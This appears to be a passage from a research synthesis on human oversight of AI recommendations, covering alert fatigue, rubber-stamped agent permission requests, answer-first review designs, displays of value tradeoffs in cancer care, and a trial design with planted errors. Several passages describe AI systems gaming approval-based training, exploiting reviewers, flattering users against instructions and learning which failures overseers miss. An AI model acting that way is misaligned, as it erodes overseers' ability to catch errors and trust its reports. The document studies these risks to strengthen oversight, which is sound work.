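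*Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 20 junior doctors in Australia about alert fatigue, the tendency to stop paying attention to frequent alerts. Many had read the alerts at first, then learned to recognise them by title or colour and dismiss them unread. Some became more careful after making a mistake, but the habit of dismissing alerts tended to return. The doctors still found some alerts useful even when they dismissed them quickly, because a glance was enough to remind them of something.

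An override can also be the right decision. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* warns against treating overrides as a measure of fatigue, since the doctor may know of an exception or have already seen the same message.

In *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice*, clinicians overrode 882 of 2,361 alerts (37%) warning that a patient's genes affect how the body breaks down certain common painkillers. From the paper's figures, the override rate works out to 60% for patients who had taken such a painkiller before and only 4% for the rest. Overrides were also somewhat more common among patients with more alerts, which could be a sign of fatigue. But a patient who has tolerated the drug is also likely to have triggered the alert before, and a clinician who knows this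 history has a reason to continue the drug.

A well-targeted alert can still change what doctors do. *Implementation of an interruptive electronic health record alert improves optimal antibiotic prescribing* describes an alert for bacterial sinusitis that concerned one decision and appeared when the doctor was making it. The share of patients who received the best antibiotic treatment rose from 7% before doctors could see the alert to 30% afterwards, although doctors typically spent only seven seconds on it. Other care for sinusitis hardly changed, so a general improvement in treatment is a less likely explanation.

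The checking rule explains why people stop reading warnings that rarely matter. The expected benefit doesn't justify even the little time it takes to read them. People could easily stop reading a display of value tradeoffs for the same reason, because almost every serious recommendation involves some conflict between objectives. A doctor who sees "depends on how survival and comfort are weighed" on every patient's screen has no reason to read it more closely for the patient whose treatment is really in doubt.

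### Approving an AI agent's actions

AI agents that write and run code often ask the user's permission before each command. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's earlier *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gave the figure as 93%. Most commands are harmless, so careful users would also approve most requests.

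A better test is to plant a command that nobody should approve. Anthropic commissioned such a test, in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks. Partway through, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and 5% after 50 or more requests.

The testers worked in an artificial environment where a mistake would have harmed nobody, so they may have cared less than they would about their own files. Those who had answered 50 requests may also have worked differently from those who saw the dangerous command early. Anthropic had an interest in the outcome, because it published the results to support replacing manual approval with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. Even so, the testers refused only 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands, which suggests that most of these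 approvals involved little scrutiny.

Users reject 39% of the whole plans the agent presents, compared with 3% of its individual requests. This may be because people pay more attention to a few substantial decisions than to a stream of small ones. But plans also give people more to disagree with, including matters of taste, so the gap doesn't prove that users read plans more carefully.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that the design of agents wears down the people who oversee them. Users have to follow long, fast-moving records of an agent's work while pursuing their own goals. As the agent does more of the task, users get less practice and become worse at spotting its mistakes. If developers then treat approvals as a sign of success and train agents on them, they may reward confident, easily skimmed summaries that further discourage scrutiny.

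Mitchell and colleagues predict this feedback loop but don't measure it. To the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, they reply that a search engine leaves the user to act on its results, whereas an agent takes actions itself. There is some evidence of adaptation. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that experienced users let agents proceed without approval more often but also interrupt them more often. These users may be watching for trouble instead of approving every step, though interruptions alone don't show that they catch the right mistakes.

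Mitchell and colleagues suggest breaks, rotation between tasks and regular practice without AI. They also recommend planting known errors in an agent's output, so that a missed error can prompt a break or retraining. This method does not rely on reviewers to notice their own tiredness. But it involves monitoring employees, and managers could use the results against them.

### The cost of disagreeing

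A reviewer who doubts the recommendation after reading the display still has to act on that doubt. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested how much a little extra work affects whether people do. They asked 2,784 people to each check ten carbon dioxide figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from tables in company reports. Participants could accept a figure or flag it as wrong, and some also had to type in the correct value for each figure they flagged.

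People who had to type the correct value made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong figures. The extra work was probably slight, since anyone who finds a mistake in a table has usually found the right number too. A bonus for accuracy made no consistent difference.

The researchers also made the AI's first three figures all correct for some people and all wrong for others. The published version of *Bias in the Loop* reports that this had no meaningful effect on people's performance. This gives some reason to doubt that radiologists in the mammography experiment followed wrong suggestions because they had first seen a run of correct ones. But those radiologists saw ten correct suggestions at the start, and three may be too few to build trust.

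People's attitudes to AI, measured a week earlier, predicted their performance better than anything else. Sceptics caught more errors and were more accurate overall, so they weren't just rejecting more figures. But the researchers couldn't assign attitudes at random, and sceptics may also be more careful in general, so persuading an enthusiastic reviewer to be sceptical might not make them more accurate.

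Extra work can also make people more likely to follow a warning. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, analysed 123,914 prescriptions that a rule-based program flagged at a Shanghai hospital in 2024. The program had three levels of warning.

| Level | What the doctor had to do | Flagged prescriptions | Share not issued |
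|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder | Nothing | 52,146 | 1% |
| Warning | Revise the prescription or give a reason | 68,341 | 54% |
| Mandatory | Revise the prescription | 3,427 | 97% |

The levels covered different kinds of error, so the requirements may not explain the whole difference. Doctors withdrew or changed 68% of prescriptions flagged for the wrong dose or frequency, but only 2% of those flagged because the drug didn't suit the diagnosis. Correcting a dose takes seconds, while changing the drug means reconsidering the treatment.

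The 97% also doesn't show that the program was right. Doctors had to comply, and a doctor who changes a prescription without considering whether the warning is correct is rubber-stamping the warning. But Tang and colleagues' figures do suggest that a notice has little effect when people can ignore it without consequence.

Together, the two studies suggest that people tend to choose whichever option takes less work. If approving an AI's recommendation takes one click and rejecting it requires a written explanation, the form encourages rubber-stamping, whatever the display shows. An organisation could ask for a short reason for either decision, but reviewers might then copy the AI's own argument, as most of the analysts advising the farming cooperative did.

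Time limits can have the same effect as extra work. In Shanghai, when a doctor gave a reason for keeping a flagged prescription, an online pharmacist could review it. The prescription could go ahead if the pharmacist didn't respond within 30 seconds, so a busy pharmacist could approve it by doing nothing. The limit ran out in 295 of 1,384 reviews, about one in five.

### Answering before the AI does

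In 2021, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested several kinds of cognitive forcing in *To Trust or to Think*, including one in which people gave their own answer before seeing the AI's. These procedures reduced overreliance compared with only explaining the AI's advice, but participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most. Mitchell and colleagues see a conflict here between pleasing users and preserving oversight.

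*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) tested whether answering first would help medical staff notice that an AI had stopped working properly. Thirty physicians and 18 final-year medical students classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. Half of the participants saw the AI's answer before they heard each recording. The other half listened and answered first, then saw the AI's answer and could change their own.

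The researchers told everyone that the AI had been 96% accurate in earlier tests, but they had scripted its answers so that its accuracy fell from 90% in the first ten recordings to 60%, 50% and finally 0%. In the last ten, the on-screen picture of the sound also came from a different recording, as a further sign that something was wrong.

Physicians' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Each case had only two possible answers and the AI was always wrong in the last block, so physicians followed its advice in the 42% of cases they answered incorrectly.

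| Result | AI first | Own answer first |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in the last block | 65% | 52% |
| Reported the decline without a prompt | 3 of 24 | 3 of 24 |
| Reported it when asked about changes | 42% | 33% |

Answering first didn't help, and the two groups' overall accuracy didn't differ significantly. In the last block, the group that answered first was 12.5 percentage points less accurate, but that difference has a standard error of about 7 points, so it could be due to chance.

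Physicians who answered before seeing the AI's advice were about as accurate in those first answers at the end of the experiment as at the beginning, but they became less confident in them. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the AI's reported accuracy led physicians to question their own judgment when they disagreed with the AI. Analysts who had already taken a position were similarly willing to give it up when their agent contradicted them.

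Confidence fell unusually fast, and the blocks always came in the same order, so some of the fall may come from tiredness. Schlicker and colleagues recommend showing the AI's uncertainty, but their AI didn't show any, so they didn't test whether it would have helped. A malfunctioning system might also report high confidence in its wrong answers.

### When the AI is usually right

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues compared using AI as a first opinion with using it as a second opinion. They gave 70 US physicians an hour to diagnose up to six written cases. They assigned 27 to consult a customised version of GPT-4 from the start. The other 43 first answered using ordinary reference sources, then gave the AI the case and their answers and decided whether to revise them. In both groups, the AI could summarise where it agreed and disagreed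 with the physician.

Physicians who saw the AI first scored three points higher overall. The difference wasn't significant, but the trial was only large enough to detect a gap of about ten points. On the final diagnosis and the next steps, the parts that would most directly affect treatment, these physicians scored 8.9 points higher (p = 0.026).

Among physicians who answered first, the AI's second opinion was useful on balance, raising the score for these parts in 52 cases and lowering it in 12.

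The AI's analysis also wasn't fully independent. Everett and colleagues examined 58 cases and found that the AI's list contained all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of cases when the physician answered first, compared with 3% when the AI answered first. The AI had seen the physician's answers and seems to have followed them, despite instructions to disregard them. A reviewer could mistake this agreement for confirmation. The obvious fix is to have the AI finish its analysis before it receives the reviewer's answer, and to show the result only after the reviewer has answered.

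The AI scored higher than the physicians in the GPT-4 trial, so following it more closely would usually have improved their results. In the last block of the heart-sound study, following the AI always produced a wrong answer. If seeing the AI first only made people follow it more, physicians who saw it first should have done better in the GPT-4 trial and worse at the end of the heart-sound study. The GPT-4 trial's results for diagnosis and next steps fit that prediction, but the heart-sound results don't. Neither order reliably makes people better at telling good advice from bad.

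Recording a first answer can still help the organisation. Suppose physicians are right 75% of the time on their own, and their mistakes are unrelated to the AI's. They will disagree with the AI in 30% of cases if it is 90% accurate, and in 75% of cases if it is always wrong. Software could detect that rise without knowing the right answers, even if no physician noticed the malfunction. Schlicker and colleagues add that answering first may help preserve diagnostic skill.

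Reviewers may take longer when they answer before seeing the AI's output. Physicians in Everett and colleagues' trial spent 688 seconds per case when they answered first and 631 when they saw the AI first. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but it grew to 92 seconds and became significant when the researchers excluded six people who hadn't followed the instructions.

### When reviewers are likely to read a display

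Reviewers are most likely to read a display when they have few cases, enough time for each, and an easy way to disagree. A group of cancer specialists who discuss 12 patients a week can spend several minutes on whether a treatment depends on how they weigh survival against comfort, but a doctor who approves 200 prescriptions a day can't do that for each one.

An organisation with many cases could show the display only when plausible changes to the weights would change the recommendation. If that happened in 10 of 200 daily cases, reading the displays would take five minutes a day instead of 100. But any filter will miss some cases. Anthropic's automated check let through 11% of the dangerous commands in its own test, where everyone could agree on what counted as dangerous. A filter for value tradeoffs depends on someone's choice of which weights are plausible, and reviewers would never see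 the display when only weights outside that range would change the recommendation.

Reviewers also need to be able to disagree easily when they have doubts. If the frail patient's doctor can select chemotherapy with one click but has to complete a form to choose comfort-focused care, the extra step favours chemotherapy even if the display presents both treatments fairly. Making both choices equally easy takes little work and gives the doctor nothing more to read.

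## How to show an overseer that a model's objectives disagree

For the frail patient, the system recommends full chemotherapy (A) if survival gets more than about 57% of the weight, and comfort-focused care (B) if it gets less. If nobody can say more than that the weight lies between 50% and 80%, the doctor should know that the system could recommend either treatment. A designer can display this in several ways, which lead the doctor to act quite differently.

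### Three displays of one conflict

The shortest form looks like an ordinary confidence figure:

> Recommended: A, full chemotherapy. 76% confident in A.

A doctor will probably read the 76% as a forecast, and either approve A because it sounds fairly high or recheck the scans because it doesn't sound high enough. Neither response helps, because the 76% is the share of weights between 0.5 and 0.8 that favour A. It gives the doctor no reason to look at a scan and doesn't show that the patient's wishes matter. It also depends on a range that the doctor can't see. The display's only advantage is that it takes a second to read.

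A second version states the condition:

> A, full chemotherapy, if survival gets more than 57% of the weight. Otherwise B, comfort-focused care.

Now the doctor knows what the recommendation depends on and can ask the patient about their priorities if unsure. But few people think of their priorities as percentages. A doctor who believes survival matters "a bit more" to this patient might choose 55% or 60% more or less at random, and the two numbers lead to opposite recommendations.

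The designer can avoid the problem by going back to the trade behind the number. Choosing A over B gains 0.30 points of survival and gives up 0.40 points of comfort, so A scores higher when

$$w \times 0.30 > (1 - w) \times 0.40$$

If the 0.30 points stand for four more months of life and the 0.40 points for the side effects, the doctor can ask the patient whether four more months would be worth having with nausea and fatigue for most of that time. The patient's answer doesn't depend on how the system scales its scores. When there are only two options, the answer also decides between them, so the doctor doesn't need the weight. Weights are still useful when there are many options, or when a hospital applies one policy to many patients.

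The third version makes no recommendation:

> The case for A, full chemotherapy, is that it adds about four months of life on average. A patient who wants to see a grandchild born, or who would regret not having tried, could reasonably accept the side effects. The case for B, comfort-focused care, is that it avoids most of the nausea and fatigue. A patient who wants to be at home with a clear head could reasonably prefer a shorter time in better health.

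If the display gives a case for each option but no recommendation, the doctor has nothing to approve and has to choose. This can fail if one case is better written, or if the doctor picks the option closer to his or her own values. Giving both cases the same space also makes the choice look evenly balanced, even when every plausible weighting of the objectives favours the same option for that patient.

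None of the experiments described so far compared these displays on a value tradeoff. A reasonable starting point is to combine the question for the patient with the two cases and leave out the 76%. Turner similarly advises analysts to be able to explain why a choice fits their question and how the conclusions might change under the alternatives.

All three versions omit C, the reduced dose, because it never ranks first on the system's scores. The screen should show C too, because a moderate error in one forecast could mean the doctor never sees the best treatment. For example, if A's survival score should have been 0.80 instead of 0.90, C would rank first at every weight between 0.625 and 0.75.

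### Six choices and the evidence for each

In the table below, "tested on value judgments" means an experiment measured the effect on questions without a correct answer. "Inferred" means the evidence comes from factual tasks and may not apply to value judgments.

| Choice | Suggested design | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to show the conflict | Only when plausible weights change the recommendation | Inferred from factual tasks |
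| Doubt about facts and about values | On separate lines | Untested |
| Reviewer states the priorities | Before seeing the advice, with time to think | Inferred from factual tasks, with mixed results |
| Default | None when the conflict is shown | Influence of one-sided advice tested on value judgments; benefit of removing it inferred |
| Detail | About three options on the first screen, the rest behind a click | Inferred from factual tasks |
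| Who sets the weights | Whoever bears the consequences or answers for them, named on the screen | Untested |

### When to show the conflict

Doctors learn to ignore prescribing alerts that appear too often, so the display should appear only if the recommended option changes within the plausible range of weights. For the frail patient, it changes at a weight of 0.57. If another patient has made clear that survival comes first, the range narrows to 0.65–0.8. A then leads B by at least 0.055 throughout the range, so a warning would only take up the doctor's time.

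The system should vary its forecasts as well as the weights before it hides the conflict. With A's survival score at 0.80, C would be the best treatment for this second patient at any weight below 0.75, so a filter that varied only the weights would wrongly treat the case as clear.

By hiding some conflicts, the filter also influences what the doctor thinks about. *U-Lens* (2026), which presents a tool for handling doubts about long chatbot answers, warns that a system's choice of which doubts to show shapes users' judgment, even when they make the final decision. It recommends letting users change the selection and switch to a full review. The doctor could have a button that shows every tradeoff in the case, including those the filter classified as harmless.

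### Facts on one line, values on another

An AI agent can be unsure about the state of the world, the consequences of an action or its own reasoning. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) argues that even a well-calibrated probability has little practical value if the user can't tell which of these it concerns. Doubt about values adds another possibility, and for the frail patient the screen could separate it from doubt about the forecast:

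> The choice depends on whether the patient thinks four more months would be worth the nausea and fatigue. It also depends on the forecast, because the reduced dose may be better if chemotherapy's survival advantage is a third smaller than predicted.

The first line prompts the doctor to ask the patient, and the second to ask a colleague or order another test. No experiment in the earlier sections tested such a split. The closest evidence concerns uncertainty about medical facts. People who read "I'm not sure" attributed the AI's doubt to different causes than people who read "It's not clear" did.

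The factual line may draw attention away from the line about values. Ordering a test is easier than talking to a patient about how much time is worth having, so a doctor under pressure may order the test and feel they have dealt with the warning.

### Asking for priorities first

Mitchell and colleagues recommend that reviewers record their own view before they see the AI's, partly so that others can audit the decision later. Experiments on factual questions gave mixed results. In the analyst trial, people who had already taken a side were still easily swayed. However, Herdağdelen and colleagues didn't assign anyone to take a side first, so the trial can't show what effect a rule requiring people to do so would have.

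For the frail patient, the doctor should record the patient's priorities, not the doctor's own. The form should also allow time for deliberation. Niederle's *Please Take a Minute* found that people's choices about helping others changed systematically over a minute of deliberation, as they responded more to the total benefit for everyone. The study tested value judgments, although generosity is very different from cancer treatment. It doesn't show that the later answer is truer, but it does suggest that a form requiring an instant answer would record something different from what the same person would say a minute later.

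Pressing people for an answer may do harm. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (Harari, 2026) analysed conversations from a randomised trial in which people reflected on their careers with either a GPT-4o agent or a written survey. Those who used the agent ended up less committed to their plans and more doubtful. The survey asked for each decision once, but the agent asked again when people hesitated, and the people it pressed most were the most doubtful at the end. Some of them were probably more doubtful to begin with, since the agent pressed people because they hesitated. Still, letting people answer "not sure yet" on a form does no harm, and for a patient who is wavering it is the accurate answer.

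If the doctor enters survival as the top priority and the system uses that to recommend option A, its agreement with the doctor doesn't independently confirm the doctor's judgment. The screen should display "on the priorities you entered, A scores higher", so that the doctor doesn't mistake the result for a second opinion.

### Defaults and detail

In the trolley experiment and the analyst trial, one-sided advice strongly influenced judgments that had no correct answer, which is the case against giving an overseer a default recommendation. It is less certain that removing the recommendation and showing alternatives makes people think harder.

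In *Agentic Path Maps*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues (2026) tested this with 48 people who reviewed the work of an AI data analyst. They start from the problem that an agent can follow its instructions perfectly and still get the wrong result for the user. In their example, a teacher asks for the price of aquarium tickets for 50 children and six adults, and the agent assumes all the children live in the state. The price is correct for state residents, but the teacher has to pay a surcharge at the door.

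Participants stated a belief about a data question, saw either one analysis or several, and then stated their belief again. When they saw only one, it was defensible but gave an extreme result. The researchers measured how far people moved towards the extreme result as a share of the distance between it and their first belief. For example, someone who starts at 10, sees an AI estimate of 50 and moves to 40 has moved three-quarters of the way. People who saw several analyses moved less towards the extreme and ended nearer the middle of the defensible results.

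Pipeline Mag's *Showing Users an Agent's Hidden Decisions Costs Effort* (2026), an AI-written news summary, reports an effect of 0.63 standard deviations and reviews that took about 138 seconds longer. The participants were novices from one university, and experts had prepared the alternatives.

People who ended nearer the middle may have just averaged the numbers on the screen without thinking about why the analyses differed. A doctor choosing between chemotherapy and comfort-focused care can't average the two. In a study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, participants who were asked what they would try next rarely suggested specific alternatives to the agent's choices. A general notice that "other weightings are possible" would therefore probably achieve little, and the display needs to name the options.

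The display doesn't need to name many options. Showing people nine analyses helped little more than showing them three, and people reported slightly more useful mental engagement with three. For the frail patient, options A, B and C fit on the first screen. The scores, the range of weights and the options that the system dropped can appear after a click. The forecasts that would change the decision should stay in view, since pilots in the NASA experiment complained about having to open menus to find them.

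*Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (2026) describes Sidecar, a similar arrangement that turns an agent's unstated choices into short cards. A card might show that the agent picked a formula for how many dishes a party needs, and the user can open the card to see the code. Pipeline Mag reports that in a test with 16 people, the median rating for considering alternatives they would otherwise have missed rose from 4 to 6, while the rating for mental demand rose from 2.5 to 5. These ratings are self-reported and don't show whether anyone made better decisions.

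The time matters as much as the effort. Spending 138 more seconds on each of 200 daily cases would add nearly eight hours of review. If a filter limited the display to ten contested cases, the display would add 23 minutes.

### Who may set the weights

The patient is entitled to decide how much comfort to give up for survival, because both affect the patient directly. But if a treatment uses a bed or money that other patients need, a hospital or public body should decide how much that counts, and should be able to defend its decision to those who lose out. If neither the patient nor the institution sets a weight, the vendor will have set one, perhaps without noticing.

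In the analyst trial, a hidden instruction set the agent's lean. Lasser (2026), in *Will we soon vote on system prompts for governments?*, asks what would happen if governments steered their staff's AI assistants the same way, but openly. Lasser also notes that the trial's task was low-stakes and fairly value-neutral, and suspects that people are harder to influence when a task matters to them or when the AI's lean opposes their own. If so, the trial may overstate how much the AI's lean would matter in the frail patient's case. The trolley experiment suggests otherwise, although its stakes were imaginary.

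Showing people a weight lets them object to it, but may not reduce its influence. The people who followed advice about the trolley knew they were reading advice. With a line such as "range agreed with the patient on Monday" or "range set by the hospital's cancer committee", the doctor at least knows whom to ask when the range doesn't seem to fit. Nobody has tested whether doctors would ask. An experiment could answer that question without settling who ought to decide.

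### Automating clear cases and referring contested ones

If the conflict matters in only some cases, people may not need to review the others. Under routing, the system decides clear cases itself and refers contested ones to a person. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) worked out when routing is worthwhile and tested the answer on a factual task, judging whether statements are true or false.

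For each statement, an AI gave a calibrated probability, *x*, that it was true. The researchers then estimated *V(x)*, the chance that a person who has seen *x* classifies the statement correctly. Since the AI alone would be right with probability max(*x*, 1 − *x*), the system should decide by itself whenever

$$\max(x,\ 1 - x) > V(x)$$

In a hypothetical example, an AI gives a statement a 95% chance of being true. A person who always agreed would be right 95% of the time, but if people overrule such predictions so often that they are right only 88% of the time, the AI does better alone. If the AI gives a statement only a 60% chance, someone who looks it up may be right 75% of the time, so that person should decide.

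People underused confident predictions, mainly because they put too much faith in their own information. The best policy automated the confident cases and sent people the uncertain ones with the AI's probability. The gain came from choosing which cases people saw, since showing them the probability added almost nothing compared with withholding it.

Agarwal and colleagues found that showing people the probability made them significantly more accurate when they had to make every decision themselves, as the law or public opinion may require. A signal with only three levels, like a traffic light, worked about as well as the exact figure.

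We can't apply this rule directly to values, because estimating *V(x)* requires correct answers. The closest substitute treats a case as clear when one option is best under every plausible weight and forecast, and otherwise refers it to whoever is entitled to set the weight. A system can also skip the question when asking would make little difference on average, as with the frail patient's narrow range of weights. Nobody has tested such a rule on real tradeoffs.

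Better AI will probably reduce the need for human review of facts. The experiment used GPT-4o. When the researchers recalculated the results for GPT-5.6 Sol, a far stronger model from 2026, the best policy still sent some statements to people but was only negligibly more accurate than full automation. Even a perfect forecast for the frail patient would not settle whether the extra months are worth the side effects. As forecasts improve, a growing share of the cases that reach people should be about values.

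Referring a case also takes time. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, reports that 80% of the delays in sessions with Anthropic's Claude come from agents waiting for a person. *Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents* (2026) describes a method that reverses the usual roles, so the agent decides and calls on people or tools when it needs them, while keeping its error rate near a chosen target. To use such a method for value tradeoffs, a hospital would have to define an error. It could count a case as an error if the system treated it as clear but the patient, when asked, prefers another option. Staff could estimate that rate by asking a random sample of patients before treatment starts.

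The main danger is that changing the range of weights changes which cases are referred to a reviewer. If the lower limit is raised from 0.5 to 0.6, the system treats the frail patient's case as clear and picks chemotherapy without referring it. A vendor can reduce referrals this way without improving the AI. The overseer should therefore control the range and regularly see some of the cases that the system considered clear.

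### Objections to displaying the conflict

A warning can protect the hospital more than the patient. If the treatment goes badly, the hospital can point out that the doctor's screen showed the conflict. Mitchell and colleagues observe that users already bear almost all of the burden of oversight, and that companies tell them to double-check results without giving them the means to do so.

Hiding the conflict is not a solution, because it may leave nobody responsible. The Hastings Center's *AI Agents Are Transforming Science Research—but Raise Ethical Red Flags* describes an essay warning of such a "responsibility gap" in research that relies heavily on AI agents.

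A fairer arrangement would make the vendor responsible for the forecasts, the patient or committee for the weights, and the doctor for asking the patient and noticing when the case doesn't fit. The hospital should also record how much time the doctor had. Mitchell and colleagues add that the reviewer shouldn't benefit when the AI's output is approved, and that productivity targets shouldn't penalize careful review.

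The stated conflict may also have little to do with what produced the recommendation. If a tool adds up weighted scores, anyone can check by calculating the flip point from the formula. The problem is serious for language models, because their reports about their own weights are only partly accurate. A hospital can test a model without involving patients by giving it the same case many times, varying how much the patient in the description cares about survival, and recording where the recommendation changes. The display is wrong if it shows a flip point of 57% but the recommendation doesn't change until 70%.

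Instructions to be balanced are hard to enforce. The career agent that Harari studied followed rules that are easy to check, such as a limit on reply length. But it praised people in half of its turns and almost never challenged them, despite instructions not to flatter them and to challenge them gently. Someone reading a single conversation could not have noticed this. "Present both options fairly" is similarly hard to enforce. Software can check whether a model followed the instruction "Give each option one forecast and one reason, in at most 40 words, in random order", though passing that check doesn't guarantee that the two reasons are equally good.

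A system might also learn to display whatever doubt gets its recommendations approved. For example, doctors might approve 80% of recommendations that express no doubt and 90% of those that mention "minor uncertainty about patient preferences". Training the system on those approvals would then put minor uncertainty on every screen, including the frail patient's, where the uncertainty is major. Mitchell and colleagues describe the human reviewer in such a setup as the part of the reward process that a system can exploit. They also warn that an agent may learn which failures its users rarely look for.

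These are predictions, and nobody has yet measured such an effect on displays of value conflict. But the precautions take little effort. Separate software can calculate the flip point, and developers can exclude from training any approvals they haven't checked against cases with known errors. Keeping whichever of two displays gets more approvals selects for the same thing as training on approvals, so designers need similar discipline.

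The last objection is that reviewers will apply their own values, so that two patients with identical wishes get different treatments from different doctors. This does happen, and even one person can be inconsistent. Some US adults gave different answers when they judged the same value conflicts twice. A fixed weight avoids this, but it treats a patient who wants more time the same as one who fears more nausea. Patients with similar priorities should get similar treatment, and an overseer can check this only if someone has recorded their priorities.

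### A test before deployment

Many ways of displaying disagreement between a model's objectives haven't been tested on value judgments, so an organisation has to find out how its own reviewers respond. Its test should measure whether the display helps them catch factual errors and whether it helps them apply the right priorities.

The organisation randomly assigns each reviewer to the plain recommendation or the new display and keeps them on it for about eight weeks. If reviewers switched displays from case to case, habits from one would carry over to the other. The trial runs for weeks because a new screen attracts attention for a while. Pipeline Mag reports that five of Sidecar's 16 users, who tried it in a single session, brought up its novelty.

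Reviewers know that some of their cases are tests, but not which ones. The test cases come from archived records, so decisions about them don't affect any patient's care. Some contain a planted factual error, such as a survival forecast that belongs to another patient. Others contain no error but involve a real tradeoff. For these, a coin flip decides which option the plain version recommends, as in the analyst trial, or which option the no-default version lists first.

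| Measure | How to record it | Result in favour of the display |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | Rejections of planted errors and of right recommendations | More errors caught, with few extra rejections of right ones |
| Verification | Whether the reviewer opens the forecasts and the patient's notes | More often on contested cases and planted errors |
| Time | Seconds per decision | More on contested cases, little change on clear ones |
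| Influence | How often reviewers choose A when the AI favours A, minus how often when it favours B | Closer to zero |
| Consistency | Share of final choices that fit the priorities recorded beforehand | Higher |

The archived records need to note what each patient wanted, and the reviewer records those priorities before seeing any advice. A choice is consistent if it fits those priorities. For example, if the patient accepted the side effects for four more months, only A is consistent. This measure excludes cases in which the patient was undecided.

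Changes over the eight weeks can also help reveal rubber-stamping. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for review times that fall while approvals stay the same, disagreement that declines as cases get harder, and reviewers who stop looking for more information when the stakes rise. Review times may also fall because a reviewer has become faster with practice, which is not a problem if the reviewer still catches the planted errors.

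The number of reviewers depends on how large an improvement would be worth having. Let *p*₁ be the share of planted errors that reviewers accept with the plain recommendation, and *p*₂ the share with the new display. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs

$$n = 7.85 \times \frac{p_1(1 - p_1) + p_2(1 - p_2)}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

decisions. If the display is expected to cut the share from 50% to 35%, this gives 167 decisions on planted errors per group.

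That would be enough if every decision came from a different person. Decisions by the same reviewer tend to be alike, so each one adds less information. The standard correction multiplies *n* by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of planted errors each reviewer sees and ρ measures how alike one reviewer's decisions are. With 20 planted errors each and a ρ of 0.1, *n* is multiplied by 2.9, so the test needs about 485 decisions, or 25 reviewers, for each display. Halving the expected improvement would roughly quadruple these numbers.

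Measuring a change in influence requires more data because influence is already a difference between two shares. Detecting a drop of 20 percentage points takes up to about 200 decisions for each combination of display and lean, or 800 in all, before correcting for repeated decisions by the same people.

A doctor who approves 200 prescriptions a day sees 8,000 cases in eight weeks, so twenty planted errors are easy to hide among them. A group of cancer specialists who discuss 12 patients a week would see only 96 real cases in that time and would soon notice something odd. Such groups need a longer test across several hospitals, or separate sessions on archived cases, where people may be more alert than usual.

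A hospital could avoid testing every possible display by using the method from the fact-checking experiment by Agarwal and colleagues. They first measured how accurately people judged statements at different levels of AI confidence, and used the results to predict how five policies would perform. They then tested all five, and every prediction was within 1.6 percentage points of the result. The hospital could run a small pilot, write down what it expects from the two or three most promising displays, and fully test only those. The method may predict less well for value tradeoffs, where wording and order could matter more than they did for plain probabilities.

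The overseer should also decide in advance which results would justify using the display. One possible rule requires reviewers to catch at least ten percentage points more of the planted errors and reject at most three points more of the correct recommendations, while influence falls and consistency rises. These results should hold both over the whole period and in the last two weeks. If the display meets the error thresholds but leaves influence unchanged, it may still be worth using for its forecasts, though the hospital couldn't claim that its doctors were weighing the tradeoff for themselves.
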